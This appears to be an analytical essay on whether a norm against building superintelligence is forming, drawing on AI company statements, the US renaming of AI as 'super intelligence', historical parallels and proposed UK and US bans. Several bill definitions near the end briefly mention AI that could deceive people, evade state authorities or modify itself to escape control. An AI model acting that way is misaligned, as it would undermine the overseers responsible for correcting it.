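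Politicians' favorite explanation for companies' calls for regulation is lobbying. In a clip that Rupar (2026) posted, Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a trojan horse". On the All-In podcast, though, he said that people who knew Amodei considered him earnest and not after regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. A useful test is whether the speaker asks for rules that would hurt his own company. Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded outside evaluators whether or not others followed. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants a slowdown that does not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead, and that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would mostly hurt his foreign competitors. So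 lobbying may well explain part of what he says.

If companies justify themselves because they fear regulation, they should do so more when a law seems likely. In September the president and vice president were refusing to regulate, and the companies gave reasons anyway, although state laws and foreign governments could still have worried them. Events in November fit this explanation better. The Democrats did well in the midterm elections and prepared bills for January that included independent safety assessments and clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm. Wang published his essay less than three weeks after the vote, and Amodei proposed his own principles for legislation the same month.

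None of these motives rules out a norm. A company that pretends to be careful still assumes that its audience expects care, and a norm consists of such expectations. But the audience may only want a safe product, as people want a reliable car, without thinking that the maker has a duty to anyone else. To find out whether a duty is involved, one has to look at what companies expect of one another when no customer is at risk.

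### What the reasons support

The statements fit the conduct norm best. All six codable statements include a claim to be careful, but this is weak evidence because almost anyone selling something risky says the same. Amodei's insistence that he is not rushing is better evidence because it suggests that he expects people to disapprove of rushing. In September 2026, Altman criticized companies for suggesting that they would slow down or act responsibly only if others did. He thought they should act responsibly whatever others did, as Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* reports, citing *The Guardian*. This is also evidence for the norm, because a company that cared only about its own position would want to make its restraint conditional on others'. But Altman leads one of the two or three companies with the most to gain from looking responsible.

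The view that no norm is emerging explains the United States government's statements about as well as the view that one is. Trump's promises to be careful have little substance, and he mentions law enforcement but no duty to other countries.

The prohibition norm has the least support. Nobody in the table denied building superintelligence out of embarrassment. Four of the six codable statements give no reason for building it, and the other two are Amodei's. He traces his argument about authoritarian powers to the founding of Anthropic, years before the campaign for a prohibition, so the campaign did not prompt it. The argument also fails the Court's test in paragraph 186, because Amodei is arguing that the proposed rule is bad, not invoking an exception it contains. Neither of the conditions for lifting the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns rivals.

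One comparison weakly supports the third reading, because it compares the same person at two dates. In January 2025 Altman looked forward to "the glorious future". By 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's other leaders felt the need to state a condition under which they would not build superintelligence, although they still intended to try to build it.

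## Euphemism, renaming and secrecy

An actor that expects condemnation may hide what it does or give it a milder name. This can be evidence of a norm even when compliance is not. A government that never tortures may have had no reason to, but one that tortures in secret probably does so because it expects people to object.

Like excuses, euphemism, renaming and secrecy can suggest what an actor thinks its audience expects. But researchers only learn of secrets that come out, so they can't distinguish a perfectly hidden act from no act at all. People also hide things for reasons unrelated to shame, and their reasons are often hard to tell apart.

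### Torture under another name

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons. Interrogators kept them awake for days, slammed them against walls and waterboarded some, pouring water over a cloth on the face to make them feel they were drowning. Officials called these methods "enhanced interrogation techniques". In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. The CIA waterboarded one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times that month, and in 2005 it destroyed the videotapes of his interrogations. When President Bush admitted in September 2006 that the prisons existed, he insisted that the United States did not torture.

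Some commentators at the time argued that torturing terrorists could be right. The administration could have made the same argument, but it accepted that torture was wrong and denied that its own methods were torture. It would have had little reason to do so if its audience had been indifferent to torture.

Fear of prosecution is another possible cause, because torture abroad had been a federal crime since 1994. This fear explains the legal memo and perhaps the tapes better than Bush's speech, since most of the voters and allies who heard him could not prosecute anyone.

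Journalists partly adopted the milder language. *Torture at Times* (2010), a study by students at Harvard's Kennedy School, found that *The New York Times* called waterboarding torture, or implied that it was, in 44 of 54 articles from earlier decades but in only 2 of 143 between 2002 and 2008. Counting how often newspapers used the word would have badly misled anyone tracking the torture norm in those years.

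Dropping a euphemism can also be a sign that a norm is weakening. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". He evidently did not expect this to lose him many votes. That is better evidence that the norm against torture was weakening than the Bush administration's violations were, because Bush's officials had broken the norm while still claiming to respect it.

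### Wars that nobody declares

Governments used to declare war routinely. The United States has not done so since 1942, though it has fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Truman agreed with a reporter who called Korea a "police action", and Putin called his invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation".

The obvious explanation for why states no longer declare war is that the UN Charter of 1945 prohibits most uses of force, so a declaration would look like an admission of guilt. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal gives a different one in *Why States No Longer Declare War* (2012). Since the mid-nineteenth century, governments have signed more and more treaties on how armies must treat prisoners, the wounded and civilians. A declaration removes any doubt that those rules apply, so leaders who worry about the burden of following them prefer not to declare. The Geneva Conventions of 1949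 also apply to undeclared wars, so not declaring war gives leaders ambiguity but no real exemption.

If Fazal is right, the missing declarations are evidence of a norm about how states fight, but little evidence about whether starting a war is acceptable. Similarly, a company that stopped using the word "superintelligence" might fear a prohibition, or it might fear the audits and safety duties that a legislature could attach to the word. Only fear of a prohibition would be evidence of a prohibition norm.

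### Covert intervention

The political scientists Michael Poznansky and Austin Carson disagree about why governments intervene in other countries secretly. Poznansky's book *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) attributes this secrecy to the rule against intervention, which states wrote into the UN Charter and regional treaties after 1945. He argues that leaders who want to overthrow a foreign government act openly when they can find a legal justification and covertly when they cannot.

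He compares Cuba with the Dominican Republic. In 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and the Kennedy administration pretended to have no part in it. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed delegates a photograph of a bomber with Cuban markings as proof that defectors had carried out an air raid, apparently without knowing that the CIA had painted the markings. Four years later President Johnson openly sent more than 20,000 troops to the Dominican Republic. He could claim to be protecting American citizens, and the Organization of American States soon lent the operation legitimacy.

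Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) explains secrecy by the wish to avoid escalation. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings against American aircraft. American intelligence found out, but Washington kept quiet. Carson argues that both governments kept the secret from their publics because they feared that publicity would create pressure for a wider war.

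The two explanations predict different behaviour from a rival who discovers the secret. If a government hides an act because it breaks a rule, a rival can hurt that government by exposing it, as Cuba's foreign minister tried to do at the UN in 1961. If the government hides the act to limit a war, a rival with the same fear may help keep the secret. But a government can have both motives. Kennedy knew that an open invasion would break American promises, and he worried that the Soviet Union would respond in Berlin, so even Poznansky's clearest case partly supports Carson.

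### Three questions to ask about a secret

These cases suggest a test for deciding whether secrecy about superintelligence is evidence of a norm.

1. Does the actor hide the goal, or only the technical detail? The CIA hid a whole programme of prisons. A drug company hides its formula but tells everyone which disease it hopes to cure.
2. Does it hide the matter from critics, or only from competitors? Secrecy that would make sense in any industry tells an observer nothing about shame.
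3. Does it change its words when its audience changes? An actor that uses a plain name among friends and a milder one in front of critics probably knows what the critics would say.

An example with invented numbers shows why the first question matters. Suppose a company would keep its training methods secret 95 per cent of the time whether or not a prohibition norm existed. Its secrecy about methods would then be no evidence either way. Suppose also that it would hide the goal of superintelligence 30 per cent of the time under such a norm and 3 per cent of the time without one. Hiding the goal would then be ten times as probable under the norm, so an observer who started at even odds and found the company hiding it should move to ten to one in favour of the norm.

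An openly stated goal is weaker evidence in the other direction. The company would be open 70 per cent of the time if the norm existed and 97 per cent of the time if it did not, so an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of a norm at about 42 per cent. If five companies each chose independently to be open, the probability would drop to about 16 per cent. Companies copy one another's branding, though, so the right figure would lie between the two.

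### What the AI companies hid

By November 2025, at least five companies had announced bids for superintelligence, and two had put the word in the name of a company or laboratory. Some added a qualifier, such as Sutskever's "safe", Zuckerberg's "personal" or Microsoft's "humanist". Adding a qualifier concedes that plain superintelligence might worry people, which fits a conduct norm, but a company gives up nothing by doing so.

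The companies did hide technical detail. OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when it left the model's size, training data and computing power out of its GPT-4 report, citing both competition and safety. When it released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw text in which the model works through a problem, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it let others download. Chipmakers and drug companies keep similar secrets, so this secrecy doesn't satisfy the first two questions as evidence of a norm.

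In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said that it would not release anything so good at mathematics for months. In September 2026 it cancelled the launch of a new model over safety concerns, according to a headline in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. In both cases the public knew that the model existed and why it was unavailable. OpenAI would not have publicized these models if it were ashamed of them, and it was plainly boasting about the first.

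A company could also build a model in secret and use it to speed up its own research, as Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). If the company hid the model because it expected outsiders to condemn it, the secrecy would be evidence of a prohibition norm. But the company might hide it only to stay ahead of competitors. Secrecy about a classified government programme would be ambiguous too, because officials would hide it from foreign rivals in any case.

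Companies have also hidden information from critics. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees agree never to criticise it or risk losing their shares. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that the companies had little obligation to share what they knew about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out. Of the companies' secrecy, this is the best evidence of a norm, because competition does not explain why they would stop former employees from complaining. But the norm it suggests is against carelessness, since the signatories asked for the right to raise concerns and did not ask the companies to stop. Even for that norm the evidence is modest, because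 ordinary firms also dislike criticism.

The third question yields little evidence. In a June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg told his staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", almost exactly what he told the public a month later.

Amodei looks like a more promising example of euphemism, since he tends to avoid the word "superintelligence". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he wrote that he preferred "powerful AI" to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks), because he thought "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is already superintelligence on a loose definition, so the term might be a euphemism. But he spelled out what he meant, and Anthropic gave the White House much the same description when it advised on AI policy in March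 2025. Its share prospectus also lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Securities law pushes companies to disclose risks, so the prospectus is weak evidence of candour, but it is hard to say a company is hiding the danger when it prints those words for investors.

### How AI became "super intelligence"

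The most conspicuous change of vocabulary came from the US government and, oddly, was towards the term "super intelligence". On Saturday 19 September 2026, Trump asked his followers on social media whether "artificial intelligence" was the right name for the technology, though he still used the old name that day when he announced an "AI Force". On Sunday, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*, he dropped "Supreme Intelligence", which he said was losing badly because it reminded people of the Supreme Court. That left "Superior" and "Extreme". In a later poll between "super" and "superior", 65 per cent of more than 50,000 respondents chose "super", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*.

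On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", would refer to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence". He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In the same speech, he rejected international supervision of AI (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

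A week later Trump signed an executive order, hours after nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order in full. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies do not have to rewrite older regulations or contracts, and the order does not change the wording of statutes.

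In the order, Trump justified the name by citing the abilities of the newest systems, but he defined it much more broadly. For now, "super intelligence" covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

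Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, stresses that the order places no duties on private parties and contains no penalty. Agencies complied anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, posted a notice that it was updating its language. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that on 28 November, annoyed with the Fox News anchor Shannon Bream for using the old term, he claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new one mandatory. He did not say for whom or how.

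These threats make the third question of the test harder to use. According to iDNES.cz's *Trump považuje za nepřítele každého, kdo nepoužívá termín superinteligence*, Elon Musk spoke of the benefits of "AI" at the White House in September, then corrected himself to "SI", and Trump thanked him. Musk changed his words for his audience, but he did so to please a president who wanted the grander term. An observer who applied the question mechanically would have mistaken the change for a sign of shame.

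### What China agreed to call it

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet claiming that Xi and Trump had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It also said the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would open a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage. Trump added on social media that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had seemed to like the name.

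Beijing answered the next day without contradicting him. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position on the term and respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still advancing and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", which implies that Xi had not already agreed to the name. Respecting the American choice also commits China to very little, since China can do so without adopting the term itself.

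China's state media kept using its own name for the talks. According to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, Xinhua reported an agreement on a bilateral AI dialogue with the same purpose and November date. In May, after Trump's visit to China, a foreign ministry spokesman had already announced a formal dialogue on improving AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

"Governance" may have been a more sensitive word than "artificial". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue on "super intelligence" but insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In September both governments described the purpose of the talks more loosely, as exchanging views. Like the states that avoid declaring war in Fazal's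 account, Kratsios seems to have worried about the obligations a word might bring.

The United States and China still used different terms at their next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump and Xi reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "SI" should not be autonomous in major military actions, while Xinhua reported that Xi wanted to ensure that "AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). China's refusal to adopt the American term is not evidence of a norm against superintelligence, because China was avoiding a new name for ordinary AI.

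### Why counting the word no longer works

Before September 2026, a government document that mentioned superintelligence almost certainly meant AI far beyond human ability. Researchers could search official texts for the word and treat each result as a statement about trying to build such AI, its dangers or a ban on it. Since the renaming, the same search of American texts mostly finds ordinary AI policy.

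In January 2025, for example, Trump ordered the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order defined AI by reference to the same statute that he used in 2026 to define "SI". The second row of the table shows the quoted phrase in the wording that agencies must now use.

| Date of wording | Sentence | What a keyword search would record | What the policy concerns |
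|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "America's global AI dominance" | No mention of superintelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| After 29 September 2026 | America's global "SI" dominance | The government wants to dominate superintelligence | Artificial intelligence |

The error could be large. Suppose an agency publishes 200 documents a month about AI, four of which discuss superintelligence in the strict sense. Before the order, a search would have found those four. Afterwards it would find all 200, so the count would rise fiftyfold with no change in the agency's views, and 98 per cent of the hits would be irrelevant.

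Reading "superintelligence" in the strict sense when a speaker means AI in general can make the speaker seem either to support a norm or to oppose one. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said of "super intelligence" that "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." Read strictly, this looks like support for a conduct norm on superintelligence, and his opposition to any global attempt to control or stifle it looks like rejection of a prohibition norm. In both cases he meant AI in general. His opposition is still some evidence, since a president who refuses international limits on any AI presumably opposes an international ban on the most powerful kind, but he was not talking about such a ban.

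Searching for the exact spelling does not reliably separate the two meanings. The White House writes two words and scientists usually write one, but journalists do not follow this distinction. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, writes "SI" for ordinary AI and also says Trump's remarks were about "superintelligence". The same article quotes the essay in which Meta's Alexandr Wang used that word in the strict sense. The Czech site iDNES.cz translates Trump's term as "superinteligence", which is also the natural translation of the scientific term.

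Since Trump's speech on 22 September 2026, American politicians have used almost the same word for film recommendations and for AI that could end humanity. Researchers therefore have to code what the word means in each text, at least for texts after that date. The safest rule is to assume that American officials mean AI in general unless they describe abilities beyond those of humans. Searching for "artificial superintelligence" also helps, because Trump objects to the word "artificial". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill from 24 September that would ban "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines the term much as Sanders does, to include any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity.

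### Whether the renaming removes a stigma

There is a fairly good case that the Trump administration wanted to remove a stigma, if the stigma is the one attached to AI. The Hindustan Times article on the order attributes the change to increasingly negative public perceptions of AI, driven by electricity prices and lost jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounds fake is also about image.

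However, this would be a strange way to escape a stigma on superintelligence, because campaigners and many scientists use that word for the thing they most want to prevent. When the CIA wanted a gentler name, it did not choose one that its critics already used for something worse. If officials in Washington had felt that building superintelligence was shameful, they would probably have avoided the word.

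A second possibility is that Trump chose the name out of defiance. Groups sometimes adopt a hostile name, as militant campaigners for votes for women did after the *Daily Mail* mocked them as "suffragettes" in 1906. Trump certainly defied the people who warn about AI, since he told the UN that their warnings were a hoax. But the names he tried first do not suggest that he had their term in mind. "Supreme", "superior" and "extreme" have little in common except grandeur, and he rejected "supreme" because of a court.

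The remaining possibility, that the name has nothing to do with any norm about superintelligence, seems the most likely. Trump likes renaming things. He had already ordered new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, and kept the Associated Press out of the White House when it would not use the new name for the Gulf. The industry also has little reason to object to the name. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, called it "just marketing", since developers want to make their models sound impressive.

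The complaints about the new name are better evidence than the name itself. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics in Melbourne, said that the term exaggerates what AI can do. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé pointed to confusion with its established meaning. Others objected to a president dictating vocabulary, and the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said that he would disregard anyone who used the phrase. In these reports, critics treated the name as inaccurate, confusing or absurd, but not as indecent. If a government had renamed its pesticide programme "chemical weapons", people would have complained about more than accuracy. The sample is small, and uneven because journalists chose whom to quote, but it suggests that by late 2026 the word "superintelligence" did not yet carry much stigma among people who weren't already campaigning against it.

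## Laws, treaties and official agreements

Laws and treaties have to be worded more precisely than presidents' statements. Their drafters usually have to define what a rule restricts, who must obey it and what happens to those who don't, which is most of what Jurkovich requires of a norm. A government that signs a treaty also gives its critics a text to quote if it later breaks the rule.

A treaty is direct evidence that a norm has been institutionalized but only indirect evidence of what its members believe, because a written rule can be much stronger or weaker than people's belief in it. The Soviet Union was one of the first members of the 1972 convention against biological weapons, but it secretly expanded its own programme afterwards. Conversely, no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although for most of that time no treaty open to all states forbade it.

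### A third of all states

Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm usually needs the support of at least a third of all states to reach a tipping point, which today means about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Those supporters must also include the critical states, without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain, which had made them, may have been. Both came out in support of the ban in mid-1997.

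By May 1997, about 60 governments, roughly a third of the world's states, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. By December, 122 had signed the Ottawa treaty, though the United States, Russia and China had not. Finnemore and Sikkink call this kind of rapid growth in support a cascade. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

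In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none has joined. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. Membership reached 65 in 2022, about a third of all states. That was enough for a norm cascade, but none of the critical states had joined, and membership grew by only about nine in the next three years.

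The most critical states for a ban on superintelligence are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan may be critical too, because the most advanced chips depend on their companies. A superintelligence ban would also need its critical states more than the landmine ban did. Every country that stopped laying mines made some people safer, whatever the United States did. But if campaigners are right that superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, one powerful state outside the ban could defeat its purpose.

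No government has publicly adopted the prohibition norm. The conduct norm has more support. The declaration on human control led by Finland and Norway had 22 adherents, about a third of the number needed. A more generous count would include the resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The United States drafted it and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, far more than the required third of states, but it concerned ordinary civilian AI and was not binding. The American government has since changed its mind about international supervision, which suggests that it gave up little by sponsoring the text.

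### How lawyers detect an unwritten rule

Like constructivists, international lawyers face the problem of inference, because they have to infer customary law from how states behave. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual method in its *Draft Conclusions on Identification of Customary International Law* (2018). A lawyer must find evidence of a general practice, meaning conduct that is widespread, representative and consistent among states. The lawyer must also find separate evidence of opinio juris, the belief among states that the law requires or permits their conduct.

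State practice includes official statements and national laws as well as physical acts, and no minimum time has to pass before a custom forms. Deliberate inaction can also count, but only if states hold back because they believe they have a legal duty to. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer over a fatal collision at sea. France argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers for collisions. The court replied that this would show a custom only if the states had abstained out of a sense of duty.

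By that standard, even if a state became able to build superintelligence and did not, its restraint would count only if it believed the law prohibited building it.

The Commission also concluded that the conduct of private actors is not practice that can create a customary rule, although it may be relevant when a lawyer assesses what states do. So the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 don't count towards a customary rule. They would matter indirectly if a government had ordered them or had criticized other companies for not pausing. A constructivist could still see the pauses as evidence of a norm among AI companies, even though a lawyer would be correct to find no legal rule.

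The Commission also notes that lawyers give particular attention to the states most involved in an activity, much as Finnemore and Sikkink do with critical states. It adds that a state is not bound by a rule if it objects openly while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. If Trump's refusal of international control remained American policy, a customary rule against superintelligence could form without binding the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories.

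### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

The International Court of Justice has already considered a prohibition that many states wanted and the most powerful ones resisted. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the court answered in July 1996 in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

The Court first looked for a treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons. States had banned chemical and biological weapons outright, but the nuclear treaties of the time restricted testing, possession, deployment and the spread of the weapons. Some created regions where no one could station them. The Court thought these treaties could foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

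The Court then looked for a customary rule. Some states argued that nobody had used the weapons since 1945 because governments believed it was unlawful. Nuclear powers and their allies replied that no occasion for using them had arisen, and that they relied on deterrence, which assumes the weapons might be used. The Court found states deeply divided over why the weapons had gone unused for fifty years, so it could not infer a shared legal belief from that record.

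The General Assembly's resolutions came closer. The Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, when 55 states voted in favour, 20 voted against and 26 abstained. The Court accepted that a series of resolutions can show a legal belief (opinio juris) gradually developing. But because many states kept voting against these resolutions or abstaining, it found that they showed deep concern without establishing a rule. In paragraph 73 the judges described a tension between a "nascent opinio juris" and a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

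The Court held, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor custom completely banned the use of nuclear weapons. It left open whether a state could use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that wording, and the president's casting vote decided it.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found an emerging belief among states that using them was unlawful, but no customary rule against it. The evidence for that belief was 35 years of General Assembly resolutions passed by large majorities. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and the General Assembly has never voted on whether building it is lawful. The court also found that treaties restricting the possession and testing of nuclear weapons could foreshadow a ban on their use but were not themselves a ban. This suggests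 that rules that only regulate AI may foreshadow a prohibition on building superintelligence, but don't show that one exists.

### From advocacy to enforcement

If no court has ruled, an observer can look at how far a proposal has advanced. Each step below requires people with more power to accept more obligations.

1. **Advocacy text.** Campaigners, experts or individual politicians sign a demand.
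2. **Bill.** Legislators put a draft law before their parliament.
3. **Non-binding agreement.** Leaders accept a commitment that no court can enforce.
4. **Enacted law.** A state binds the people and companies under its authority.
5. **Treaty.** States bind one another.
6. **Enforcement.** Officials investigate and punish violators.

The order of these steps is rough. A treaty can come before national laws, and a strict national law may matter more than an empty treaty. The steps measure only how institutionalized a norm is, so an observer has to record separately what each text limits. A text may limit the goal of building superintelligence, how developers pursue it, or only what armed forces do with AI.

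| Text | Step | Its definition of superintelligence | What it limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian campaign statement | Advocacy text | AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Goal | More than 30 lawmakers backed it at launch |
| Sobel's bill (UK) | Bill | AI that can seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the authorities | Goal | Government does not support it |
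| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (US) | Bill | AI that surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Goal, and the manner of developing other advanced AI | In committee until Congress ends in January |
| S. 2938 (US) | Bill | AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most fields and might modify itself to escape control | Manner | No floor debate |
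| White House accord | Non-binding agreement | None in the strict sense | Manner | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Non-binding agreement | None in the strict sense | At most, the manner | Announced 25 September 2026 |
| Shenzhen understanding | Non-binding agreement, unwritten | None | Military use | Announced November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Enacted law | None | Manner | In force since August 2024 |
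| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty | None | Manner | Open for signature since September 2024 |

No text that restricts the goal of building superintelligence has got further than a bill. The texts that have gone further regulate how people develop or use AI, and none of them defines superintelligence in the strict sense. This evidence favours a norm on conduct over a norm against the goal itself, though most of these texts are about AI in general.

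Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. European legislators were willing to ban some uses of AI in the act, such as social scoring, but they did not ban building superintelligence. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU all signed on the day it opened for signature, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

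### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, on 8 September 2026. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence.

The bill's definition is unusual because it does not mention intelligence. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system that could only hack might therefore qualify. A system that far exceeded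 people at nearly every task would qualify only if it could also overpower or evade the state, though it probably could.

The draft would make it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. People could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the destruction of the model. The ban would also bind the government, and it sets no condition, such as scientific consensus, under which it would end.

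Other clauses cover steps toward superintelligence. Trying to have AI systems do much of AI research without close human direction would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence. Developers would also have to take precautions against their models getting better at cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring money or designing dangerous technology.

The draft's most revealing provisions limit the defences available to a developer. A defendant could not argue that the work was meant to bring benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. In deciding whether the defendant had been reckless, a court would count precautions against creating a superintelligence in the defendant's favour, but not precautions for managing one. A judge could still consider efforts to reduce the risk when passing sentence. A conduct norm requires only that developers manage the work carefully, and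 companies most often defend themselves by saying that they are careful. Because the draft would remove that defence, it clearly codifies the prohibition norm.

It has modest support. More than 70 parliamentarians have urged the government to adopt it. Sobel, writing in *PoliticsHome*, cites a larger coalition of over 125, but its members agreed only that superintelligence is a security threat and that the most powerful AI needs binding regulation. People who hold the conduct norm could agree to both points. Each figure is less than a tenth of the two Houses' combined membership.

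The bill is also unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that these very rarely become law, since they lack parliamentary time and government backing. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The British state's position therefore supports a conduct norm at most.

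Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium, in which a peer argued that a law can matter even if nobody can yet do what it forbids. The peer cited Baroness Harding's comparison with research on human embryos. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. Parliament made this law in 1990, and other countries adopted the same limit, although scientists did not come close to reaching it until 2016.

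The comparison shows that a state can write a norm into law before the technology exists, but it also suggests that keeping such a rule requires little sacrifice until then. In 2021, five years after researchers had approached the limit, the main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its blanket opposition to going beyond it.

### The American bills and the midterms

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version the next day. The bill would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

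Sanders and Casar narrowed their ban before introducing it. In their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban included AI that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a test that existing models arguably meet. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced text covers a system that beats people in most domains, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore still cover some systems below superintelligence in the strict sense, which means far exceeding people at nearly everything.

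The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would also cover some systems that are not superintelligent by any definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

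The pause has a much clearer boundary, since it would apply to systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure each year. Until the department had staff and rules, developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. After that, they would need a charter from the department.

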